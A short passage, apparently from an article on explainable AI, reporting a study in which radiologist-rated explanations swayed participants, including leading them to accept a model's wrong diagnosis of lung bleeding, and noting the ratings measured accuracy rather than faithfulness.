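The benefit depended on whether the explanation was as good as the advice. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. Participants did worse when the model was right but its explanation was poor, and good explanations led them to agree with the model when it was wrong. In one case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanations led participants to accept the diagnosis. The ratings measured medical accuracy rather than faithfulness, so the study can't show whether a more faithful map would have helped the doctors notice the error.
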